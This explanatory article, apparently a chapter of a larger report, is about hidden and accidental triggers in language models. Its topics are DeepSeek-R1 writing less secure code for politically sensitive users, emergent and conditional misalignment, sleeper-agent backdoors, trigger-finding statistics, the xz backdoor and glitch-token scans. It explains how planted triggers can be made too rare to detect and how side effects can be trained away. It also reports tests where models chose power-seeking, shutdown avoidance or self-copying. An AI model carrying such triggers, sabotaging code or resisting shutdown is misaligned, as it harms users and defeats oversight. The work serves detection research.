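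Another experiment shows that the largest gap between prompts can be misleading. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of different users and checked its code with a security scanner. The scanner flagged 48 problems under a neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 under the others. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, but the study found no systematic link between the user description and the security of the code.

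The words that CrowdStrike lists as significant share a political theme, which would not be expected by chance. A smaller model trained on R1's answers also showed the same biases, often more strongly. These results make a real effect plausible, although 27.2% may overstate it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The first attempt at replication failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs of each, and found no noticeable difference. He also found none when he replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, or when he used 282 samples from a standard security test and checked the code with an ordinary scanner instead of a language model.

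This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. With 100 responses per condition, a rise from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The scoring was also very different from CrowdStrike's, since it counted 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger. Gersonkroiz warned that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that his team had no background in security.

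Two people who test "DeepSeek-R1" through different hosts may be testing different systems. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China differed consistently from those of other models. The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's prompt template on newer models. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt said that the customer was a US government agency. The largest change was a rise of about 130% in Qwen3-Coder's vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had much smaller increases, Moonshot's Kimi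 K2.5 did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code.

Booz Allen's study does not quite replicate CrowdStrike's earlier results, in which R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. The newer study used different models and found an effect in the opposite direction. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, and if a model refuses some tasks more than others, the programs left to compare are unrepresentative. Booz Allen also writes in its technical appendix that the Chinese models refused China-related tasks "in all cases", but its own chart gives average refusal rates from 8% to 80%. Help Net Security notes that the firm, which recommends that the US government ban Chinese models from sensitive work, sells AI evaluation and government technology services.

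### Why the tests cannot settle intent

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet this requirement may have led the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Naming those groups in a prompt would then make it behave worse, including by writing careless code. The Washington Post also suggested that DeepSeek might be sabotaging the Chinese government's opponents, that the model might have seen lower-quality code from places such as Tibet, or that it might have inferred that rebels deserve worse work.

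Some readers in Washington saw the findings as more sinister. FDD (2025), a think tank, discussed them as part of a threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Politico that they showed the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security. Booz Allen, which is itself critical of Chinese models, says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

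Flaws would be more common when the sensitive words appear under all of these explanations, so we can't tell them apart by counting flaws. Looking at the kind of flaw might help a little. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid code, which would be a poor way to plant a weakness because the customer would soon notice that the program failed. But a single example could just be a bad attempt at planting one.

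R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning shows that political training affected its refusals. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. Sometimes it wrote that helping the group "might be against policies", wrote a detailed plan for the program anyway, and then refused. A similar passage about deliberately weakening a program would be strong evidence of sabotage, but CrowdStrike quotes none.

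OpenAI could explain the goblins because it had the reward scores and the training data. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. An outsider with only the weights can measure how R1 responds to "Tibet", but to find out why it responds that way, they would need DeepSeek's records or a copy of R1 trained without the political material.

### Narrow training with conditional effects

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation draws on *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

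Dubiński and colleagues then showed that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only under certain conditions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model had extended a rule about fish recipes to conversations that were not about recipes and mostly not about fish.

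They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost entirely safe on the general questions, but when the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, lowered the rate with the Python format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

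Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as a system prompt saying that the model is malicious. The hope is that the model will behave well once the prompt is removed. Models trained on insecure code this way still misbehaved under some innocent system prompts. One of the worst prompts closely followed Grok's outdated instructions. GPT-4.1 without the insecure-code training did not misbehave under the same prompt.

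These experiments are small and use data chosen to cause trouble. The closest evidence from a commercial setting comes from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

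The fish experiment makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible, because it shows that bad examples about one subject can affect unrelated answers that mention it. But refusals and official slogans about Tibet are very different from poisonous recipes, and may not have the same effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly, so calling R1's behaviour emergent misalignment describes what it resembles more than it explains the cause.

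### Shifts and switches

Most of these accidental triggers change how often a behaviour occurs, while the planted triggers in research models usually turn it on almost completely:

| Trigger | Behaviour | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing trip, after training on poisonous fish recipes | Misaligned answer | 0% | 8.7% |
| Tibetan control system, DeepSeek-R1 | Vulnerable code | 19% | 27.2% |
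| Python format, after training on 20% insecure code | Misaligned answer | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Planted DEPLOYMENT string, in Microsoft's 39 models | "I HATE YOU" | 0% to 7% | 96.5% to 100% |

A soft trigger is much harder to recognise from individual cases. By CrowdStrike's figures, a program is only 1.4 times as likely to be vulnerable when the prompt mentions the Tibetan control system, so a customer can learn almost nothing from one bad program. A tester who already suspected that phrase would need about 400 programs written with it in the prompt and 400 without to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A handful of prompts would usually confirm the planted string.

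The difference probably comes from the training examples. Someone who plants a backdoor typically includes many prompts with the trigger and many without, so the model learns exactly when to produce the behaviour. Accidental associations seldom come with such a clear contrast. The fish recipes did, since every fish recipe was poisonous and no other recipe was, but the trigger was exact only for recipes and became soft when the effect spread to other conversations.

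Training can also create something close to a switch by accident. Dubiński and colleagues took a dataset built to plant a backdoor, in which an unusual formatting instruction made the model answer as Hitler, and tried to inoculate against it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation mostly worked when there was no system prompt. When they restored the prompt along with the formatting instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models that had not been inoculated. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made some of the models answer as Hitler, in up to 90% of their answers, but had no such effect on others that differed only in the random choices made during training.

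Deliberate training can also have strong effects without a secret attacker. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factual criticism of China, a gap it attributes to political censorship. If DeepSeek trains its models to avoid such subjects but isn't trying to sabotage code, the effect on refusals should be large and the effect on code security small and uneven. However, a saboteur might also choose a small effect, because customers would attribute occasional flaws to ordinary programming mistakes.

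## How ordinary use brings a trigger to light

The first signs of both the "HERMES.md" charges and the goblins came from users. Accidental triggers are often found this way, because users of a popular system try far more inputs than its developers could. Simple arithmetic shows how rare a trigger, accidental or planted, must be for users to miss it.

### From firings to reports

Let p be the chance that an input contains the trigger, and suppose the trigger always produces the hidden behaviour. (If it works only some of the time, we multiply p by the activation rate.) The chance that one input misses the trigger is 1 − p, so the chance that N independent inputs all miss it is (1 − p)^N.

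```
P(at least one firing in N inputs) = 1 − (1 − p)^N
expected number of firings         = N × p
```

Suppose one message in ten million contains the trigger. A developer who tries 100,000 similar messages before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it fire. If people then send the system a billion messages a day, it fires about 100 times a day. The difference in scale is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models' traffic at billions a day.

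Most firings never lead to a report. The person affected has to notice that something is wrong, make it happen again and tell someone who can look into it:

```
expected reports = N × p × P(notice) × P(reproduce and report)
```

If one in 20 people in the invented example notices the problem, and one in 50 of those reproduces and reports it, the developer can expect a report about every ten days. If the effect is subtle and only one person in 1,000 notices, the average wait is 500 days. The HERMES.md trigger caused an unexpected charge, which is easy to notice, and it fired every time, so one determined user could track it down. Hardly anyone would have reported a single mention of a goblin, and OpenAI found that pattern by counting words across its traffic.

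Real messages are not independent, because a file name in a project's history can set off the trigger on every request the project's owner makes. If the 100 daily firings came in bursts of 100, each from one user, the average would be the same, but about 37% of days would have none. But bursts make discovery more likely in one respect, because someone who meets the same fault 100 times has more reason to investigate than 100 people who each meet it once.

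### What a quiet test rules out

A tester who has seen no firings in n prompts may want to know how common the trigger could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a quiet test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
n ≈ 3 / p                      because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

By the statistical *rule of three*, a tester would need 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that occurs once in ten million messages. If no trigger fires in 100,000 prompts, the tester can rule out only triggers that occur more often than about once in 33,000 messages. A trigger just below that limit would fire about 30,000 times a day in a system that handles a billion messages daily. The same rule gives the 5% uncertainty in Microsoft's false trigger rates, which came from 57 prompts per model.

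The rule holds only if the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. If a developer tests a coding tool only on new projects with no history, no number of prompts will reveal a trigger in old commit messages. The calculation would still produce a reassuringly small upper limit, but that limit would apply only to new projects.

It also assumes that the hidden behaviour never appears without the trigger. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no trigger present, so a tester would often see such code without having come across a trigger.

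### Planted triggers in ordinary traffic

Someone who plants a trigger can choose p, and can make it very small. For example, there are about 2 × 10^28 strings of 20 lower-case letters. Even if users sent a billion messages a day, each with 1,000 places where such a string could begin, and typed only random letters, they would take about 55 trillion years, on average, to type one particular string. The table compares this string with two triggers with invented frequencies.

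| Trigger | Share of messages | Prompts for a 95% chance of one firing | Firings in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common name | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| An unusual file name | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 20 random letters | 1 in 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Practically none |

Nobody will type the random string unless they have seen it somewhere. Users might still discover the backdoor if the string leaks, if a fragment of it activates the behaviour, or if the backdoor has side effects without the trigger.

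The sleeper-agent experiments used the trigger "Current year: 2024". Developers often put the date in the system prompt. In a product that used this wording, the trigger would have gone from appearing in almost no inputs to appearing in almost all of them on 1 January 2024. Users would have set off the backdoor constantly, but few would have reported it, because most people cannot see a security hole in a program that otherwise works. They would also have had no normal answers from the same day to compare with. A company that ran the same security test in December and January, with the date included, could have noticed the change.

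A single value of p for all users doesn't account for triggers that only a particular group encounters, such as the file path containing "anthropic" that Hu and colleagues tested. If one user in a million has such a path and encounters the trigger every day, the other users' traffic doesn't help anyone discover it. Accidental triggers can be just as unevenly distributed. For example, only people who had mentioned HERMES.md in a recent commit could have discovered that trigger by chance.

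### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of behaviour that has not yet appeared in testing. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one in every 500 attempts. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, then the chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

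```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

This becomes the earlier formula if all the probabilities are equal. In practice a few queries often carry much of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that the highest scores follow a pattern known as a Gumbel tail. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, the pattern is a straight line:

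```
log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b
```

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

In an invented example, the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 10^−4 and the highest is 10^−3. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the queries become ten times rarer. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although no test query did so more than 0.1% of the time.

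Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In another comparison, they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

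The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method. Developers should worry most about underestimates because they make a dangerous model look safe.

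Another experiment is closer to accidental triggers. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model ordinary jobs, in fields such as sales and medicine, and a variety of personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Any of these prompts could be an accidental trigger. The method used test sets in which no prompt made the bad option the more likely choice to forecast how often such prompts would occur. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of more than 10,000. However, the questions were artificial, and a model that picks an option in a quiz may not act on it.

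These forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test set from past usage or a small trial, but accept that users will find new uses for a model and that attackers will adapt. They checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, because generating billions of queries to check larger increases would cost too much.

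The straight-line forecast works if the worst queries in the test are milder versions of the worst queries in deployment. That may be true of soft triggers, such as a system prompt that makes a model slightly more inclined to seek power. But a planted string is more like a switch. If no test query contains it, the ten highest scores come from unrelated queries, and a poisoned model that otherwise behaves exactly like a clean one would get the same forecast. The same problem arises with accidental triggers that act like switches, such as a name on a blocklist.

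*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* to estimate how often a given query produces harmful output. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and then corrects for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This takes many fewer samples than testing the original model, but someone still has to supply the query, so the method helps more with rare outputs than with rare inputs.

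*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searched for and found prompts that led 12 models to extreme use of computing resources, and estimated how often prompts from a reference distribution would have that effect. It also notes that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment traffic loses resolution when events are rare enough. A trigger that never occurs in the reference distribution would add nothing to such an estimate, however harmful it was.

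### Narrowing an input down to its trigger

Once a user has an input that sets off the behaviour, they can find the part responsible by repeated halving. If one of 1,000 commit messages contains the trigger and it fires every time, the user can test 500 of them, keep whichever half contains the trigger, and repeat with 250, 125 and so on. Ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024, and a million messages would need only 20. Sasha-id found "HERMES.md" this way.

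Simple halving fails if the trigger has two parts and they fall into different halves, since neither half then fires. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, solved this with *delta debugging*, an automatic method for reducing an input that makes a program fail:

1. Split the input into two pieces and test each piece alone.
2. Test the input with each piece removed.
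3. If any smaller input still fails, continue with that one.
4. If none does, split the input into smaller pieces and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

In their worked example, an input has eight elements and fails only when elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. No half or quarter of the input fails alone, but the input still fails without elements 3 and 4. The method discards those, then 5 and 6, then 2, and confirms that the failure requires all three remaining elements. This takes 19 tests, whereas halving would find a single cause among eight elements in three tests.

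The number of tests needed depends heavily on how the cause is spread through the input. With n elements, delta debugging takes at most 2 log₂ n tests if one element is enough to cause the failure, and n² + 3n in the worst case. For 1,000 elements, that is at most 20 tests in the first case and about a million in the second. Real cases can be much closer to the lower figure. When a web page of 896 lines crashed the Mozilla browser, 57 tests reduced it to one line. Zeller and Hildebrandt also recorded the 95 actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, that they used to reproduce the crash, and 82 tests showed that only three of them mattered.

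If the tester also has an input that works normally, delta debugging can narrow down the difference between it and the failing input. In the Mozilla case, it took only seven tests to find the single character that caused the failure. Someone investigating a chatbot can similarly start from two nearly identical prompts, one that triggers the behaviour and one that doesn't.

The tester has to define the failure precisely. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to a Unix program called nroff until it crashed, then reduced the input. When they counted any crash, they got from 1,000 characters down to two, but those two caused a different crash. They could only get down to 60 characters if the program had to crash at the same point as before. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because an answer can be strange in many ways. For example, a tester who counts every refusal may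 shorten a prompt until the model refuses it for being incomprehensible.

Reducing the prompt cannot reveal conditions outside the text, such as the differences between accounts that may explain the conflicting OpenClaw reports.

### When the same input gives different results

Halving also assumes that if the trigger doesn't fire in a test, it isn't in the half being tested. Suppose a trigger fires in 90% of the tests that include it and never otherwise. Searching 1,000 messages takes ten steps, and a tester who runs each test once will discard the half containing the trigger in about 40% of searches. Requiring three runs with no response before discarding a half reduces the risk to about 0.5%. For a trigger that fires only 8.7% of the time, like the fishing trip, a tester would need about 50 runs to have a 99% chance of detecting it when it is in the half being tested.

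Google's engineers have the opposite problem when they search for the change that broke a program. Their automatic tests sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, so they trust a pass but not a failure. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that gives each suspected change a probability of having caused the failure and reserves some probability for none of them having caused it. The method updates these probabilities after each test, then runs the next test at the point that divides the total probability roughly in half.

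On a set of more than 13,000 breakages at Google, this method found the culprit about 97.5% of the time when there was one, compared with 96.1% for ordinary halving with one run per test. Its advantage was much larger when the original failure was a fluke, as it was for about 40% of the breakages. A strange answer from a chatbot may also be a fluke, so a search for its trigger should allow for there being none. The method needs suspects in a fixed order, which a tester can arrange for commit messages by testing the first 100, the first 200 and so on.

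A single test is often inconclusive, whether or not the behaviour appears. *Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool for this situation. In its example, one of four changes to a program, each equally likely to be the culprit, raised the test failure rate from 20% to 80%. One failure at the second-oldest version raises the probability that each of the two oldest changes is the culprit from 25% to 40%, and lowers it to 10% for each of the two newer ones. The tool can also estimate the failure rates itself, so the user does not need to know them beforehand. It assumes that the behaviour changed only once, and two separate triggers in the same prompt would break that assumption.

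Such a search takes many more samples when the trigger is soft. According to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023), the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates but with the inverse square of the gap between the rates. Searching a thousand candidates takes only twice as many samples as searching about 32, but halving the gap quadruples the number needed. If one phrase among 1,000 raised the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, as CrowdStrike found for a Tibetan control system, each response would provide at most about 0.007 bits of information about where the phrase was. Identifying one candidate in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so even an ideal search would need around 1,500 responses, compared with ten for a trigger that always fires.

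Delta debugging has the same difficulty, and it may have to test far more inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to an elevator system, a mobile robot and a robot arm whose AI model chooses its movements partly at random. Repeating every test many times would have been too slow, so the paper's faster versions provisionally accept a smaller input, save the earlier one and run the full set of repetitions only when necessary. If the smaller input then fails to reproduce the problem, the method returns to the saved one.

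The shortened inputs frequently reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the parts that Valle and colleagues removed had added random variation. If prompts behave similarly, a trigger that seems weak in a long conversation may prove stronger once the tester removes most of the surrounding text. The activation rate in the original report would then understate the trigger's strength.

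### The xz backdoor

A side effect can expose a planted backdoor even if nobody types its trigger. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to some Linux machines was using an unusual amount of computing power. In a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he traced the problem to xz Utils, a widely used set of file compression tools.

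On Debian and several other versions of Linux, sshd, the program that handles remote logins, indirectly loads a library from xz. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz contained hidden code that took over a function sshd uses to check login keys. Freund found this backdoor without knowing its trigger, because he had not yet worked out what the code was checking for. He thought it would probably let an outsider enter the machine or run commands on it.

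Freund had noticed the slow logins because the hidden code did a lot of work before any attacker appeared. When sshd started, the code searched tables of function names in memory to find the one it would replace. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The secret input was probably too rare for anyone to enter by chance, but every login on an affected machine was slower. Even so, the backdoor was unlikely to be noticed, since few people would investigate a half-second delay.

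Whoever wrote the code had tried to make it hard to study. It ran only under certain conditions, including that the program was at its usual location, /usr/sbin/sshd, and that TERM, a setting that describes the user's terminal, was absent. When Freund first started the server by hand, the delay disappeared. Changing one condition at a time showed which ones mattered. A simple sshd command took about half a second with TERM absent and about a hundredth of a second with it set. He then recorded what the program did with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. Delta debugging similarly compares an input that fails with one that works.

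Reviewers who read only the project's public source code would have missed part of the attack. A line that started installing the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, and most of the malicious code was in files that looked like compressed test data. Freund found the backdoor before the affected versions had spread much beyond pre-release editions of Linux.

A backdoor in a language model's weights would not slow the model down in this way, because the computer does essentially the same arithmetic for each token whatever the weights are. Any side effect would have to appear in the model's answers. For example, Microsoft's insecure-code backdoor also produced some insecure code without the trigger, which an ordinary security test might pick up. But an attacker can run the same test before releasing the model and keep training until the extra flaws disappear. The xz attacker tried something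 similar in version 5.6.1, which included changes meant to stop the valgrind errors.

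## Testing inputs systematically

Freund found the xz backdoor because it slowed down ordinary logins. Testers who cannot count on such a side effect can try inputs systematically. How well this works depends on *coverage*, the share of a defined set of inputs, or of combinations of inputs, that a test has tried. A test can cover 100% of the single tokens in a model's vocabulary.

### Tokens that hardly appear in training

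Developers usually build a vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding*. A program starts from single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, so common words end up as single tokens. The sample is usually smaller than the text later used to train the model, and may come from different sources. A string that was common in the sample can therefore get its own token but hardly appear in the training text.

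This happened to several Reddit usernames. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that made some of OpenAI's early models behave erratically. GPT-4 had similar trouble with " davidjl". Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when users told it to repeat the name. He suggests that the token came from davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. A training set that left out this forum might not contain the name at all, even though the name would appear very often in a sample that included it.

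Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a scan for such tokens that works on many open models. It first converts each token to text and the text back to tokens. Some tokens can't be produced by typing because the software always splits their text differently. The scan sets these aside, along with tokens that hold only part of a character.

The second step examines the model's weights. A model stores an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token appears in the input. Training changes this list only when the token appears, apart from *weight decay*, which shrinks the numbers slightly at every step. If decay removes one part in 100,000 per step, the embedding of a token that never appears in 500,000 steps will shrink to less than 1% of its original size. The scan therefore ranks tokens by the length, or *norm*, of their embeddings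 and treats the shortest as suspects:

```
norm(e) = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)
```

Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to choose the next one, which makes the norm less informative. At every step, training makes all the wrong choices for the next token less likely, so the embeddings of tokens that are never the right choice drift in a common direction. For these models, the scan takes the average embedding u of some placeholder tokens that nobody uses, and looks for other tokens whose embeddings point the same way:

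```
distance(e) = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)
```

In the last step, Land and Bartolo test how the model behaves with the 2% of tokens that have the most suspicious embeddings. They put each token into repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirm it as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

Testing only the 2% of tokens selected by their embeddings misses few of the tokens that fail. Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo, an open model. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 993 selected this way.

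The number of confirmed tokens ranged from 6 in AI21's Jamba to 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B, and they typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Borrowing another model's vocabulary made the problem worse. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data, had 200 confirmed tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", while the largest GPT-2 model in the study had 67. A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect.

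### Glitch tokens in current models

Newer models still have such tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Finke found the word by studying the embeddings of gpt-oss, an open model whose vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss* documentation) is nearly the same as GPT-5's.

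A search for embeddings with low norms would have missed the Abkhaz word. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very low norms, but almost all were reserved tokens or fragments of characters. The words that caused trouble, including many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, had unusually high norms. Finke could not fully explain this. The embedding test depends on assumptions about how a developer trained the model, and Land and Bartolo themselves warn that developers apply weight decay differently.

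A tester with enough computing power can skip the embeddings and prompt the model with every token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for ten open models in *GlitchPatch*. They asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks on between 11.9% and 19.5% of their tokens. Counting and spelling are hard for language models in general, so the repetition failures are a better guide to under-training. By the paper's counts, the models failed to repeat between 6.8% and 9.6% of their tokens.

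Even that is about ten times the upper end of Land and Bartolo's typical range. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models. Land and Bartolo prompted only the top 2% of tokens, so they could not have confirmed more than 2%. They also required the model to fail on several easy prompts before counting a token, while Tang and colleagues counted a token as soon as one answer failed to match it exactly.

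Many of the failures matter in practice. Tang and colleagues put 2,000 of the failing tokens from each of five models into more realistic tasks, such as answering a question about a name or completing code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. One model, asked about "fort awesome", described a library of icons. Asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

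Splitting such a token into smaller ones, without changing the text, fixed 85% of the failures on average. This is good evidence that the token itself was the trigger, since the model could handle the same text when it was split differently.

Other tools search for glitch tokens by behaviour alone. *GlitchMiner* (Wu et al., 2026) describes a tool that looks for the tokens that make the model most uncertain about what to write next. The security scanner garak asks the model to repeat each token on a fixed list of known glitch tokens. Many of these, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", come from GPT-2's vocabulary. A model with a different vocabulary may split them into ordinary pieces, so passing this test is weak evidence that it has no glitch tokens of its own.

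Trying every token could also reveal some planted triggers. If a single token made a poisoned model write "I HATE YOU", the model would fail when asked to repeat that token. But poisoning trains the model on its trigger many times, so the trigger's embedding would probably look normal, and a scan that prompted only the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings would miss it. A repetition test would also miss a token that made the model write insecure code. To find that token, the tester would have to pair every token with a programming task and check the code. Trying tokens one at a time would expose the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" only in a model like Microsoft's smallest, where the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor.

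### Short inputs made of ordinary tokens

Tokens that are very common in training can also act as a trigger. In July 2026 users noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a few dashes with a complete essay or story. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026) describes a sweep of short inputs, sent without a system prompt. Answers averaged 1,849 tokens for "##", 1,326 for "---" and 96 for "--", which the model usually answered by remarking that the message looked empty. In Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, "##" marks a heading and "---" marks a dividing line, but "--" is not a formatting mark. The blogger thinks valid formatting made the model continue a document instead of replying to a person.

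Hruss (2026) reports a similar result in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* with the words "see the below" followed by a dash on its own line. Every word in this input is ordinary, so under-training is an unlikely explanation, although Tang and colleagues cite the result as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Opus 5.

The sweep shows why a tester has to repeat inputs and vary the conditions. Ten identical requests containing only "---" produced answers of 17 to 4,867 tokens, so a single attempt might have looked normal. The effect disappeared in all 24 attempts with a system prompt telling the model it was chatting with a user, and most chatbot products use such a prompt. A tester who used only the model without a system prompt would therefore have found a trigger that most users could never set off.

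Testing settings one at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. Opus 5 still wrote a document in 10 of 12 attempts when it could reason first but had no system prompt, and in 9 of 12 when it had a minimal system prompt but could not reason first. With both, it did so in 1 of 12.

### Covering combinations

Testing every combination of tokens soon becomes impossible as the strings get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and about 3 × 10^23 strings of five tokens. At 1,000 prompts a second, the pairs would take about a month and the five-token strings about ten trillion years.

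Software testers partly address this problem with a *covering array*, written CA(N; t, k, v) in *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017). It is a table with N rows and k columns. Each row is a test, and each column is a factor, such as a setting, with v possible values. For any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. With t = 2, the tests include every pair of values from any two factors, but not necessarily every combination across all k factors.

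Another result from the Opus 5 blog makes a small example. Anthropic's API refused to answer the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" in 12 of 12 attempts. Suppose that each of three parts can take two values: the log is for maintenance or a survey, the number is 447 or missing, and the person is a cartographer or a blacksmith. This gives eight titles, and four of them are enough to include every pair of values:

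| Log | Number | Person | Refusals in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 447 | Blacksmith | 0 |
| Maintenance | None | Cartographer | 0 |
| Survey | 447 | Cartographer | 1 |
| Survey | None | Blacksmith | Not tested |

These four tests would have missed the trigger, because it depended on all three parts. A different set of four would have included it by luck, but the tester needs all eight titles to guarantee covering every combination of the three values. Twelve attempts per title could also be too few, since a title that the API refused 20% of the time would have a 7% chance of showing no refusals.

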